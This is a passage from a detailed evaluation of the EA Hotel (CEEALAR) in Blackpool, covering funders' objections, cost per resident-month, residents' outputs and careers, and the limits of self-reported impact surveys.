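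The manager at the time, Toon Alfrink, agreed that advice was extremely important. He gave each resident 15 minutes a week and admitted that he was unlikely to be an expert in their subjects. But he said that mentors were scarce throughout the movement, and that it was better to let people work things out by themselves or from books than to have them wait at home for a mentor. He also said that residents were not beginners, as they averaged 4.6 years of university education and 4.8 years of work experience.

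The critic replied that most residents would otherwise be studying or working outside the movement, not sitting at home, and would nearly always learn more that way. Alfrink accepted that someone who turned down a job at a large international organisation might lose by coming. But he thought a software developer who would otherwise have drifted away from the movement, or a founder who would have taken a mediocre master's degree, would gain. For those two, the critic suggested a part-time project or a job at a start-up. Another reader had tried working part-time with no local community or oversight, and had largely failed because of the isolation. Both sides described real kinds of people but disagreed about how many of each lived at the hotel.

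A low bar could also keep people on projects that they ought to drop. One reader of the 2019 appeals noted that many residents listed self-study as their main activity, often in vague terms, and said that most people would call this unemployment. Colbourn had procrastinated through most of his own PhD, and in that time had discovered the ideas behind effective altruism and researched 3D printing, which later became his business. So even before he opened the hotel, he wanted to leave people free as long as they meant well. But one case can't show how often free time turns out like that. CEEALAR's later limits on the length of a stay are a better answer, since they restrict how long the hotel supports someone it misjudged.

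### Can one success justify everything?

If one large success is enough to justify the hotel, no run of failures can prove that it is a bad investment, because a supporter can always say that the success is still to come. Colbourn acknowledged this danger, mentioning Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward justifies spending any amount. He replied that sensible investors often put small amounts into risky projects with large possible gains. There were few projects like the hotel, so supporting them would not use up the movement's money. If the hotel failed, he expected to lose about £50,000, mostly from running costs and selling the building at a loss.

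That was a good reason to try the hotel for a year. It became weaker as spending grew, because a single success now has to repay far more money than Colbourn first risked. In early 2019 the hotel's critic already doubted that donors should spend a six-figure amount to find out whether it worked. Another commenter worried that if the hotel failed, funders would refuse to try a more selective version, which might have succeeded.

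Supporters could meet this objection by saying in advance what would count as a success, how many successes they expected and by when. In 2019 the hotel's managers set out a detailed mathematical estimate of its expected value, but some readers found it hard to follow and several donors wanted to see finished work instead. In late 2025, when a reader asked for success stories, CEEALAR named ML4Good, an organisation that runs AI safety training camps, as the project where the hotel had probably made the most difference.

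### What funders said in 2019 and 2023

In spring 2019, Habryka gave the most detailed public assessment by a grant-maker. He was inclined to recommend a year's funding. He liked the safety net, and thought the movement should reward people who acted on an idea that others had only discussed. But he thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, though not great harm. He worried about its publicity, about the culture that might develop among dedicated and frustrated people living together, and about who would manage it.

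Colbourn answered each point. He said the hotel had never sought publicity. *The Economist* had approached it, a reporter and photographer from *The Times* had turned up at the door, and the managers had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka then mostly withdrew that criticism, though he still thought something had gone wrong. On the culture, Colbourn said residents kept in touch with the rest of the movement and often travelled to its events. He agreed that he did not want to manage the hotel for long, but said he could not start hiring a replacement without secure funding. Habryka thought all of these problems could be solved, but the fund apparently never gave the hotel a grant.

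In a November 2019 comment under the EA Hotel's emergency appeal, Nicole Ross of EA Grants gave her reasons for the refusal to fund it. She had doubts about the hotel's management, including its choice of residents and projects. She saw a potential for interpersonal problems and was concerned about how the hotel had handled a staffing issue. She also thought an excellent version of the hotel would have dealt better with the press.

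Colbourn replied that the management had not been too bad, and suspected that he and Ross disagreed in principle about whom to admit. He called the criticism of his press relations a little unfair, since nobody had told him what he should have done. He also said there had been no further trouble in the past year. A colleague of Ross's answered that the Centre for Effective Altruism had advised Colbourn on both the press and the staffing issue. She added that most applicants do not get EA Grants, and that the refusal did not mean the hotel had done anything unusually bad.

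That explanation fits other comments from 2019. The first person to answer the question in *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising* said the hotel was not as good an opportunity as the top charities. A donor who gave £3,200 that March thought foundations had more reason to hesitate than individuals, because one bad project could damage a funder's reputation and individuals risked less. This may explain part of the delay, but Ross's reasons were mainly about how the hotel worked.

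SFF was one of the hotel's funders in 2023, according to CEEALAR, but turned it down in a later round that year for reasons that are unclear. On Manifund that year, Renan Araujo asked for examples of successful projects that would not have happened without the hotel, its expected success rate, and any cases of harm. CEEALAR apologised for its lack of concrete data and promised to do better before it next applied for money. It gave rough estimates of what former residents were doing, and said it did not think anyone had lost opportunities by coming to Blackpool.

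Marcus Abramovitch, another Manifund user, thought the hotel was a decent opportunity and generally preferred funding it to funding independent researchers. He had apparently assumed that it was in London. Cillian Crosson pointed out that it was in Blackpool, which he described as a significantly less desirable place to live, but he thought the hotel might still be worth funding.

### The facts in dispute

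Much of the disagreement is about facts that a donor could check. Supporters believe that a pound buys several times as much working time in Blackpool as through an ordinary grant. Whether it does depends on the full cost per resident, including staff, repairs and empty rooms.

The two sides also disagree about the hotel's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what residents achieved and what they would have achieved without it. In 2019 the EA Hotel estimated from residents' own reports that more than half the value of their output was due to the hotel. Critics thought many residents would have done similar work anyway or learned more in a job.

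Supporters expect people who live together to work harder, help one another and let staff see clearly how they are progressing. Habryka and Ross worried that the same closeness could lead to conflict or harm. Some supporters think residents do their best work when left alone, while others think they need mentors, deadlines and a set programme.

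## What a month of a resident's time costs

In the year to October 2024, housing one grantee at the hotel for a month cost the charity about £910. Colbourn had estimated £475 in 2018, which is about £600 in 2024 prices. The hotel was still cheaper than London, but the saving was much smaller than he had expected.

### The 2018 estimate

Colbourn budgeted about £87,000 a year for 16 residents and a live-in manager. Just over £40,000 of this was fixed. Staff accounted for £30,400 of that, including £20,000 for the manager and £6,500 for a weekend manager. He allowed £5,000 for maintenance and about the same for basic bills, insurance and training. The other £46,600 or so depended on the number of residents. More than half of it was for their £30 weekly stipends, and most of the rest was for food, at £2.75 per person a day.

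Dividing £87,000 by 16 gives about £5,400 a year per resident, a figure Colbourn also used. His main estimate of £5,700 may include the manager's food and lodging, which he valued at nearly £4,000. He left out the cost of the building because the project could sell it later. He budgeted £145,000 to buy the hotel and set it up, which would have added £38 a month per resident if spread over 20 years.

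He underestimated the cost of staff, repairs and heating. According to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023), wages were 2.7 times his figure by that year and repairs more than four times. His budget left roughly £5,000 at most for light and heating, but the charity spent almost £22,000, although consumer prices had risen by less than a quarter. Stipends fell from about £25,000 in his budget to £2,994, so his estimate included personal expenses that most residents later had to pay themselves.

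### What the hotel claimed and what it spent

In January 2019 the EA Hotel put its cost at £6,000 per resident a year, or £500 a month. When it made its emergency appeal that autumn, it had spent an average of £5,700 a month on the whole house over the previous five months. The house was apparently full, because one reader had wanted a room that year and could not get one. If one person lived in each of the 17 bedrooms, the cost was about £335 per resident a month.

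Costs were much higher in the year to October 2021, when the Charity Commission recorded spending of £211,632. The original building had space for 14 to 18 grantees, according to the *Annual Report 2021/22*. Even if 18 people had stayed all year, each would have cost £980 a month. The public record does not break down the total, which may include one-off expenses. CEEALAR's GoFundMe page still advertised a cost of about £6,000 a year, or £500 a month. The page dates from June 2020 or later, since it calls the hotel a charity.

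In 2023, donors on Manifund discussed a figure of $1,400 (about £1,150) per resident per month, which was realistic. CEEALAR spent £16,300 a month that year and reported that about 80% of its places were occupied from March to August. If that percentage refers to the original building, 11 to 14 grantees lived there at a time, and each cost between £1,135 and £1,460 a month.

Near the end of 2023, CEEALAR gave a much lower figure of £625, which it got by dividing running costs of £12,500 a month by an average of 20 grantees. Those running costs were almost a quarter below what it had spent per month over the previous year, and the original building did not have enough rooms for 20 people to have one each. The renovated hotel next door had added space, but the charity's later reports suggest that grantees did not fill it.

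In 2024, CEEALAR claimed a cost of just under $1,000 (about £780) per resident per month at its target of 20 residents, but it missed that target. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) put grantee occupancy at 56%. The charity had said on Manifund that it could house up to 27 people, so 56% would be an average of 15.1 grantees. Dividing that year's spending of £165,577 by 15.1 people over 12 months gives about £910 a month each. If the hotel had 30 places, as the trustees had once planned, the cost would be £820. Some of the money paid for patrons and visiting groups, so the cost of the grantees alone was somewhat lower.

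The table puts these figures into 2024 prices. UK consumer prices rose by about 26% between 2018 and 2024.

| Period | Basis | Residents | Cost per resident-month | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Colbourn's estimate | 16 | £475 | £600 |
| January 2019 | public claim | about 20 | £500 | £620 |
| Mid-2019 | spending | 17, if full | £335 | £415 |
| 2020/21 | spending | 18, if full | £980 | £1,180 |
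| 2022/23 | spending | 11–14 | £1,135–1,460 | £1,165–1,500 |
| Late 2023 | public claim | 20 | £625 | £640 |
| 2023/24 | spending | about 15 | £910 | £910 |
| 2024 | public claim | 20 | £780 | £780 |
| 2026 | budget | 20 | £1,125 | £1,080 |

Payments from residents reduced the cost to donors only slightly. According to a summary of CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023*, about 7.4% of its funding came from former residents and guests. The sliding scale of charges could reduce the cost to donors more, since a grantee who pays the £900 maximum covers nearly all of the average cost for 2023/24.

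### Why empty rooms are expensive

Most of the hotel's costs stay the same when a grantee leaves. In 2022/23, stipends and "direct expenses", which were probably mostly food and supplies, made up about 22% of spending. If the same share of spending in 2023/24 depended on the number of grantees, each one added about £200 a month, and the remaining £10,800 a month was fixed. Divided among 15.1 grantees, the fixed costs came to about £715 each. At the trustees' target of 80% occupancy, or almost 22 grantees, they would have been £500 each, and the total cost per grantee would have fallen from £910 to £700.

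The value of a donation therefore depends on what it pays for. If the hotel is open and has a spare room, another £200 will support someone there for a month, and CEEALAR can fairly quote that figure to a donor who wants to help fill the room. If the hotel would otherwise close, donors have to pay the full average cost.

Filling the rooms also requires enough suitable applicants. CEEALAR hosted 60 grantees in 2023. If an average of 20 lived there at a time, as it claimed, the average stay was about four months. At that rate, it needs five new grantees a month to keep 20 places occupied. In July 2024, CEEALAR aimed to receive 5 to 12 applications a month. It would have to accept more than 40% of applicants if it received 12, and all of them if it received five. By comparison, EA Grants had accepted fewer than 5% of its applicants.

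Shorter first stays make it harder to keep the rooms full. If every grantee left after six weeks, the hotel would need about 14 newcomers a month to fill 20 places. Extensions reduce that number, but they also give staff a financial reason to extend a stay when nobody is waiting for the room. A higher standard for residents may still be worthwhile, but if it leaves rooms empty, each resident will cost more.

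### What the 2026 budget would buy

The 2026 budget of £270,000 comes to £22,500 a month. That would be £1,500 per resident with 15 residents, £1,125 with 20 and £833 with 27. In spring 2026, CEEALAR described a community of 15 to 20 people, so £1,500 and £1,125 are the most relevant figures. Even with 20 residents, a month of one resident's time would cost almost a quarter more than in 2023/24.

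The appeal is unclear about whether the budget includes the £30,000 roof repair. If it does not, charging the whole repair to 2026 would add £125 a month for each of 20 residents. Spreading it over a 20-year life would add about £6. Routine maintenance is a larger recurring cost, with repairs averaging almost £18,000 a year in 2021/22 and 2022/23, or about £75 a month per resident.

The budget is about £104,000 higher than spending in 2023/24. CEEALAR did not give a breakdown, but its plans for 2026 included:

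- a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people
- two hackathons of one to two weeks
- mentoring and regular meetings with staff
- follow-up surveys of former residents after 6, 12 and 24 months

It also had a director's salary to pay. With 20 residents, the increase comes to £435 per resident-month.

A fellowship could offset part of its cost by filling empty rooms. Suppose 15 people live at the hotel throughout the year and 15 fellows join them for three months. The average number of residents over the year rises to almost 19, and the cost per resident-month falls from £1,500 to £1,200. The saving disappears if the fellows take rooms that other grantees would have used.

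CEEALAR wrote that a resident would have to pay £20,000 to £30,000 or more to get its mentoring, peer learning, events and other support separately, but it did not show how it reached this figure. Even £20,000 spread over the longest permitted stay of 12 months would be about £1,670 a month, more than the hotel's entire budgeted cost per resident. The support may be valuable, but an estimate of its price elsewhere does not show that residents needed it or would have bought it.

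### The comparison with research grants

On Manifund, CEEALAR compared its monthly cost of just under $1,000 per resident with an average of $5,500 for an independent researcher, based on payouts by EA funds. By these figures, an independent researcher costs at least 5.5 times as much. A year earlier, CEEALAR had put the ratio at about three. The ratio rose partly because the new figure for the hotel assumed 20 residents. In 2023/24, with 15 grantees, the hotel cost about $1,170 a month per grantee, which gives a ratio of 4.7.

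The two amounts also cover different things. A grant of $5,500 a month is about £52,000 a year. If all of it were taxable, a self-employed researcher in England would keep about £3,400 a month to cover rent, food, equipment and perhaps a desk in an office. Some of it might also go into savings or support a family. Hotel residents get a room, food and somewhere to work, but most have to pay for everything else themselves.

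For a donor who cares only about how much time a donation buys, the hotel is cheaper, but only part of the difference in price comes from the hotel itself. Someone willing to live in a small room in Blackpool with almost no income could also accept a much smaller grant. The hotel's own saving is the difference between the cost of housing that person there and a grant that covers the same modest standard of living.

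### A fairer comparison with London and Blackpool

The cost of a month at the hotel should include the building and the resident's own spending. A 7% yearly return on the £177,000 Colbourn paid for the two buildings would add about £70 a month for each of 15 grantees. His 2018 allowance for personal expenses would be about £165 a month in 2024 prices. Adding both to the charity's spending gives a total of about £1,145, which excludes renovations Colbourn paid for and his unpaid work as director.

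In 2018 Colbourn thought a frugal person could live in London on £15,000 a year, or about £1,580 a month in 2024 prices. That estimate is low but not absurd, since UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, set its minimum tax-free stipend for doctoral students in London at £21,237 for 2024/25, or £1,770 a month. On these figures, a month at the hotel cost 65% to 72% as much as a month in London.

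CEEALAR's claim that it costs roughly half as much as London would have been close to correct if grantees had filled 80% of its places in 2023/24. The full cost per resident would then have been about £910 a month, or 51% to 58% of the London figures. Under the 2026 budget, with 20 residents, it would be 73% to 82% of them after adjusting for inflation. Universities give doctoral students somewhere to work, while an independent researcher in London might have to rent a desk, so these percentages may slightly understate the hotel's advantage.

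The difference is smaller still for someone who could live independently in Blackpool. Visit Lancashire's *Deneside*, a tourist-board listing for a guest house near the seafront, gives 2023 and 2024 prices of £25 to £35 a night with breakfast. Visit Blackpool's *The Norwood* lists a single room elsewhere in the town at £25, or £750 for thirty nights. Food adds about £210 in 2024 prices, which is double Colbourn's budget because a guest might not have a kitchen, and personal expenses add £165. The total is about £1,125, almost the same as the hotel's full cost in 2023/24.

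This comparison is rough, because a guest house might charge more in summer or less for a long stay, and its rooms may be poor places to work. Still, it suggests that most of the saving over London comes from Blackpool's low prices rather than from running a shared hotel. A shared house would be cheaper still. Colbourn estimated in 2018 that people who did their own cooking and cleaning could live in one for about £3,500 a year, or £370 a month in 2024 prices. The hotel mainly adds company, workspaces and help from staff.

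These costs also weaken Colbourn's claim that a Londoner would have to be about four times as productive as a hotel resident. The 2018 costs differed by a factor of only 2.6, so for the claim to hold, living at the hotel would have had to increase a resident's useful work by about half, or more than four extra hours on an eight-hour day. By his own estimate, residents would have gained at most two of those hours from doing less housework. If they had shared rooms, as his budget allowed, the cost of living there would have fallen to about £4,000 a year and the factor would have risen to 3.75, before any gain in working time.

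With the full 2023/24 costs and his estimate for London, the factor falls to about 1.4. Two extra working hours a day would raise it to 1.7, but residents probably save less time than that, because they now take turns cooking and make their own breakfast and lunch.

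## Who stayed, what they produced, and what would have happened anyway

About 200 people had stayed at the hotel by mid-2023. An estimate by CEEALAR that year implies that about 33 of them were working on effective altruism causes only because of the hotel, at a cost of roughly £20,000 each. A staff member made the estimate from incomplete information about former residents. Outside sources confirm that several of the residents' projects were real, but seldom show what would have happened without the hotel.

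### The residents

In November 2019 the EA Hotel counted about 7,600 person-days over its first 17 months, an average of 14 or 15 people at a time. The average rose to about 17 in the summer of 2019, then fell to about 11 in the year to October 2020 because of the pandemic. Numbers were low again in the second half of 2022, even after the charity had reopened to new grantees. The hotel hosted 60 grantees in 2023, more than in any of the previous three years. In November 2025 CEEALAR reported 66 so far that year, up 36%, which implies 48 or 49 in 2024.

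These totals count a week's stay the same as a year's. If about 20 people lived at the hotel at a time in 2025, as CEEALAR said, the average grantee stayed for a little over three months.

The EA Hotel reported that about half of its early residents worked on AI safety or other risks to human survival, and that they accounted for about 45% of the person-days up to November 2019. In 2023 CEEALAR said that between a third and half of its guests at any one time worked on AI safety alone. By the end of that year, more than 95% of recent applicants were working on global catastrophic risks. These figures count different things, so they don't form a single trend, but applicants interested in global poverty or animal welfare had become rare.

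Some residents still worked on other causes. The *Our Alumni* page on CEEALAR's website lists 23 people who stayed from January 2023 onwards. Nine to eleven of them worked on AI safety or were preparing to, depending on whether machine ethics and part-time study count. Others handled communications for a health charity, prepared to run effective altruism's national group in India, or volunteered for ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster. Former residents choose whether to appear on the page, so it may not be representative.

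Residents in 2019 averaged almost five years of work experience, but in 2024 CEEALAR said most of its grantees were at an early stage. Many were changing careers, including a musician, an architecture graduate, a graphic designer and a property market researcher. The people profiled in 2019 came from Britain, Sweden, Italy, Canada and Australia.

### The lists of finished work

The hotel published running totals of what residents had produced. The table combines the November 2019 list with the one in *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* (CEEALAR, 2020), published a year later.

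| Since May 2018 | To October 2019 | To October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on residents | £110,400 | £170,200 |
| Part paid by residents | £17,900 | £24,200 |
| Person-days | 7,600 | 11,800 |
| New projects supported | 3 | 3 |
| Posts on the movement's discussion sites | 46 | 102 |
| Papers published | 2 | 5 |
| Online course modules completed | 18 | 23 |
| Events on AI safety and related risks | 3 | 5 |
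| Jobs and internships at EA organisations | 4 | 8 |

By October 2020 residents had published one post for every 116 person-days of residence and one paper for every six and a half person-years. That is a low rate for full-time researchers, but many residents had come to study or change careers. The managers warned that the output lists left out unpublished work, private study and long conversations. They also counted CEEALAR as one of the three new projects in 2020.

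For many items on their list, the managers estimated the probability that the work would have happened without the hotel. They gave 15% for Davide Zagami's paper on AI safety, for example, and 50% for Max Carpendale's interviews about consciousness in insects and other invertebrates. These estimates make the list more useful because readers can discount work that would probably have happened anyway.

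Justin Shovelain, who worked for a research group called Convergence, wrote or directed 19 forum posts in the year to October 2020. The managers thought there was an 80% chance that the posts would have appeared without the hotel, so they could attribute only about four to it. Samuel Knoche, who was teaching himself machine learning, wrote 19 posts on subjects such as education, his reading and the writings of Peter Thiel. The managers gave each a 1% or 5% chance of appearing otherwise, so they could attribute nearly all of them to the hotel. People with an employer or an established project would usually have done their work elsewhere, while newcomers' work depended more on the hotel but was often less important. Even after this adjustment, the number of posts does not show which group justified the cost.

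The managers also acknowledged that a resident who would not have written a particular paper without the hub might have done something equally good or better instead. They planned to ask residents to compare the two, and partly attempted this in the case studies they published later that month.

### The 2019 estimate of expected value

CEEALAR, then still called the EA Hotel, tried in spring 2019 to calculate whether a donor should support its residents or pay an EA organisation to hire one more person. In each case, the gain was the value of a person's work minus the value of what that person would otherwise have done. The managers then compared the gains for the same amount of money:

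relative value = (gain per resident ÷ cost per resident) ÷ (gain per employee ÷ cost per employee)

They broke the value of someone's work into the quality of the project, the number of productive hours and the size of the person's professional network. They assumed that each new contact was worth less than the one before, because nobody has time to work with everyone. For people who had come to study, they suggested reducing the value of future work by 10% or 20% for each year of delay.

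Residents reported an average of 40 productive hours a week at the hotel and estimated that they would have managed 29 elsewhere. They also expected to gain about 21 professional contacts. Fifteen said they would otherwise have done the same work while supporting themselves with a part-time job. Three said they would have had an ordinary job outside the movement, one would have looked for other opportunities, and one would have continued research to make AI more capable. So most residents thought the hotel had sped up work they already intended to do.

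Residents also said that they got 2.2 times as much done at the hotel on average, although their hours rose by only 38%. The managers explained that some residents had compared different kinds of work when they answered. The hotel is responsible for 27.5% of a resident's output if they would otherwise have done the same work for 29 hours a week instead of 40, and for about 55% if they really get 2.2 times as much done.

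Suppose a donor can fund a resident for £6,000 a year or an employee for £60,000, and the employee would otherwise do nothing useful. On the figures for hours, and ignoring differences in their networks, the hotel is the better use of money if a resident's work is worth at least 36% as much as the employee's. On the 2.2 figure, the threshold falls to 18%. At the hotel's actual cost in 2023/24, with the employee's salary adjusted for inflation, the thresholds rise to about 53% and 27%.

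The managers did not say how valuable the average resident's work was compared with an employee's. They called this perhaps the crux of the calculation and asked donors to use their own intuition. One reader pointed out that an hour of research can be worth far more than an hour of editing social media posts, so adding up productive hours could mislead. The managers agreed and suggested adding depth of work as a separate factor.

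A second part was meant to test a range of assumptions with a computer simulation. In October 2019 the EA Hotel scheduled it as the ninth post in its fundraising series, but the ninth post was instead the 2020 list of outputs. The published part gives a method and some survey averages but no final estimate of the hotel's value.

### Linda Linsefors and AI Safety Support

After an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, Linda Linsefors went home to Sweden, where she found it hard to continue her research alone. She then came to the hotel in Blackpool, where she studied, collaborated on two research posts and tried web programming. She also helped run a workshop on rationality and found she enjoyed organising. By November 2019 she had run two AI safety workshops and an unconference, a meeting in which the participants decide the programme.

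She told the EA Hotel that in Sweden she would have studied and done research at about 30% of her current rate, and that none of the events would have happened. In 2020 she said that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, probably would not have existed without the hotel.

A participant in the August 2019 unconference published a field report, so at least one event has an account from someone outside the staff. Her claim about her own productivity is also more credible than most, because she had recently tried working alone in Sweden and could compare the two. It is harder to know whether she would have discovered elsewhere that she had a talent for organising. The hotel gave her a cheap venue with catering and an audience interested in AI safety, which would have been difficult to find in her home town.

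### ML4Good UK

Two residents, Nia and George, met at the hotel and in 2023 launched ML4Good UK, which runs short training camps in AI safety. CEEALAR supported the project and hosted its camps. One of the organisers later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation, which in late 2025 had an 18-month grant to run 18 camps, according to CEEALAR.

Two participants wrote independently about the British camps. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* describes one in March 2024, and *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* describes a free ten-day camp at the hotel that September, with people from all over Europe. The reports confirm that the organisers carried out their plan to run camps.

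Neither organiser has publicly estimated what would have happened if they had not met. CEEALAR wrote in 2023 that the two were helping ML4Good expand to additional countries, which implies that ML4Good already ran camps elsewhere, so someone else might have started a British version. The strongest case for the hotel is that it introduced the organisers, gave them a place to hold the camps, and probably made the British programme start sooner. How much credit it deserves for the later organisation depends on what the co-founder would otherwise have done.

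### The podcast host and the film-maker

In its November 2025 appeal, CEEALAR quoted a former resident who hosts what they called the largest French-language podcast on AI safety. Without the hotel, the host wrote, "I might still be editing videos for toxic online business courses right now." CEEALAR's impact page lists, among its career changes, a freelance video editor who became an AI safety podcaster, who is probably the same person.

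Both accounts come from CEEALAR, which did not name the host or the podcast, so a donor can't check the audience's size or ask how the host got started. The career change sounds real and valuable, but "might" means the host could have found another way out of the old job.

Bryce ran a film-making business before he stayed at the hotel to prepare for a career in AI safety. In 2023 he received funding to manage Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs projects to support the field. He called his stay pivotal and said it had given him time to research and apply for jobs. His new role is better evidence than his testimonial, since a funder had to judge him worth paying. But he did not say what he would have done without the hotel, and the funder's decision can't show whether he needed it to get the role.

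### Derek Foster's vaccine research

Derek Foster had studied health economics and had run out of money when he first came to Blackpool in 2018. He worked there on a report about happiness and public policy, then got a job at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruism research organisation. He later returned to the hotel while employed. In 2020 *Clinical Infectious Diseases* published research he had worked on about how trials that deliberately infect volunteers could speed up the development of a Covid-19 vaccine.

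The paper is one of the easiest outputs to verify because anyone can look it up. The hotel was unusually modest about its contribution, estimating a 70% chance that the paper would have happened anyway. Foster thought he would have done similar work without the hotel, but perhaps to a lower standard. He was not sure how he would have paid his rent for the first couple of months.

A commenter from Rethink Priorities said its employees at the hotel paid the full cost of their stay. The hotel may have been most important to Foster in 2018, when it got him through a short period without income. By the time he did the vaccine research, he could probably have afforded to live elsewhere.

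### RAISE and the people who passed through it

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a charity that made an online course in AI safety. Before it moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, it had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, spread across several countries. At the hotel it grew to the equivalent of 4.3 full-time staff and, according to the EA Hotel, worked about four times as fast. Its money ran out in November 2018, and free lodging kept it going until an experimental grant arrived three weeks later.

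RAISE is the clearest documented case of a project that achieved little of its original aim. It closed in 2019 after consulting the Long-Term Future Fund. The hotel claimed credit for keeping the project going for eight extra months and argued that this had taught the team why the idea did not work. If 4.3 people worked on it throughout those months, that came to about 34 person-months of work.

Davide Zagami turned down a software job in Italy to join RAISE. When it closed, he co-wrote a paper on wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task, and presented it at a workshop at a major AI conference. He thought taking the job in Italy might have delayed his work on effective altruism by about a year or made him lose touch with the movement.

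Hoagy Cunningham, an Oxford graduate, also worked for RAISE. He thought there was a 60% chance that he would otherwise have taken a corporate job in London. By October 2019 he was working at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and looking for a way into AI policy. The move to government fitted his plans, but he had applied to the civil service anyway, so it is unclear how much the hotel changed his career.

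### A prediction that donors could check

Kris Gulati had places to do an economics doctorate at Nottingham or Manchester, and said in 2019 that without the hotel he would have had to take one. He stayed in Blackpool to study mathematics and apply to more competitive universities, such as Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics. He expected a better university to lead to better research and more money to donate, and thought these benefits would far exceed the cost of his stay.

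In 2020 he took up a place at Glasgow. He still called his time at the hotel incredibly valuable and thought he would have learned only half as much mathematics elsewhere. He had also finished old papers and heard about scholarships from other residents. But donors who relied on his 2019 forecast would have expected a different outcome. Most of the other residents profiled that year have no published follow-up to check their forecasts against.

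Counting papers and jobs can miss useful stays. Jaime Sevilla stayed at the EA Hotel for a week to try research in game theory, and decided against working independently on technical AI safety. The week cost about £100 and may have saved him from spending a year on unsuitable work. The hotel published his account among its testimonials in January 2020.

### Careers after Blackpool

CEEALAR says on its impact page that it has supported more than six organisations and 100 long-term projects, and it gives 15 anonymous examples of career changes. A software engineer became a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI policy, and a data scientist became a research engineer at the UK AI Security Institute. At least 11 of the 15 moved into AI safety or related campaigning. Three became independent researchers. That may be what they wanted, but it is often the insecure position that brings people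 to the hotel.

The 15 are a small fraction of the 300 or so people who had probably stayed by late 2025. CEEALAR chose them as good examples and did not give dates or say what they would have done if they had not stayed.

Admission to outside programmes is stronger evidence of ability, because the people who run them have no reason to favour the hotel. The trustees reported that grantees were accepted in both 2021/22 and 2022/23 to SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In 2021/22 at least one grantee also joined the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from other sciences into the field. The trustees did not say how many grantees applied or how many were accepted.

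CEEALAR's annual target is for 50% of grantees to develop careers that focus on public benefit, in which it included further study and internships as well as jobs at charities. The trustees repeated the target in three successive annual reports but did not publish the percentage achieved. They wrote that many grantees were experimenting, so they couldn't expect everyone to succeed. That is reasonable, but the target is so broad that a student who returned to university might count towards it.

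### The survey figures

In a November 2025 appeal, CEEALAR claimed that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere. That is slightly more than double, close to the 2.2 times that residents reported in 2019. The appeal did not include the question asked, the number of people who answered or how CEEALAR calculated the average.

Longer hours can't explain most of a 106% increase, because someone who would otherwise do 29 productive hours a week would have to do almost 60. Alexandra, a former resident, estimated a gain of at least eight hours a week, and Carpendale said in 2019 that the hotel had not made him more productive. He valued it for other reasons, including that he thought there was a 75% chance he would not have got his job at an animal charity without it. The 106% figure may partly reflect people switching to work they considered more important, in which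 case it measures their opinion of the work as well as their output.

CEEALAR also reported that 89% of respondents thought it had done more for their impact than EA Global, the movement's main series of conferences. Most people would expect to get more from several months with like-minded housemates than from a few days at a conference. The comparison would be more useful to a donor if it included the cost of each.

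CEEALAR surveyed former residents in 2023 and found that 80% of respondents worked on effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. It did not publish the response rate. That same year, it estimated that at least half of the 200 or so guests it knew something about still worked on the movement's causes. Both results can be true if people who still did this work were more likely to reply. For example, if 100 of 200 former residents replied and 80 of them worked in the movement, a true share of 50% would mean that only 20 of the 100 who did not reply were still involved.

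### The cost of one additional person

The 2023 estimate came from CEEALAR's operations manager, David, in reply to a potential donor on Manifund. He thought at least half of the roughly 200 guests, or about 100 people, still worked on effective altruism causes. He also thought at least a third of that half, or about 33 people, could not have started or continued without the hotel, and that roughly ten were in high-impact roles.

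By the middle of 2023 the hotel had spent about £660,000. This includes £170,200 up to October 2020, the spending the Charity Commission recorded for the next two years, and three-quarters of the spending for the year to October 2023. Dividing £660,000 by 33 gives about £20,000 per additional person. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Additional people | Cost per person |
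|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR's 2023 estimate | 33 | £20,000 |
| With the purchase of both buildings (£177,000) | 33 | £25,000 |
| Estimate holds for only 100 of the 200 guests | 17 | £40,000 |
| 15% had no alternative, instead of a third | 15 | £44,000 |
| 15% had no alternative, and only 100 guests | 7 or 8 | £88,000 |
| Ten high-impact roles, a third due to the hotel | 3 or 4 | £200,000 |

The 15% comes from the 2019 survey, in which three of 20 residents would otherwise have had an ordinary job outside the movement. It is a rough substitute, because the 2023 estimate concerned only people who were still involved years later. Still, it suggests that one in three may be too high. Most residents in 2019 expected to continue their work, but more slowly, if they had to support themselves.

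Even the people who had no alternative might have joined the field later. Knoche thought his career plans would have taken at least two years longer without the hotel. If two years was the typical gain, £20,000 per additional person bought two years of work rather than a whole career. That would be £10,000 a year, compared with about £52,000 for the average independent researcher, which would be cheap if the work was equally good. At £88,000 per additional person, the figure would be £44,000 a year, and the advantage would almost disappear.

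These costs, however, assign all of the hotel's spending to a small group of people. They leave out the value of helping everyone else work faster and of anything residents produced during their stays. A donor who believed that most residents really did twice as much work would value the hotel much more.

The number of people in high-impact roles is also hard to interpret. David's examples were an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI. Some people in AI safety think working inside these companies makes them safer, while others think it speeds up dangerous technology. Colbourn later left his post to work on slowing or stopping that technology. A donor who agrees with him might count some of these careers as harmful.

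### Problems with asking residents

CEEALAR collects much of its evidence from residents as they leave, through a survey called the *End of Stay Report*. In the introduction, staff call careful answers "one of the most important things you can do to help CEEALAR thrive." They ask residents to be honest, including about what does not work, but also explain that funders rely on CEEALAR to show measurable results and that residents' answers provide "the evidence we need to secure continued support."

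Residents who have just had months of free or cheap housing know when they answer that a good report could help keep the place open for friends who still live there, and they may hope to return themselves. This can raise the average answer even if nobody lies. Grateful residents may credit the hotel for a decision they had already made, or overestimate how badly off they would have been without it.

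In 2024 CEEALAR exempted patrons, the guests who paid full price, from its impact measurement. Patrons had less reason than grantees to feel indebted to the hotel, so their answers would have been a useful check on the grantees' answers. The hotel now gives patrons a separate survey when they leave, but it has not published a comparison of the two groups.

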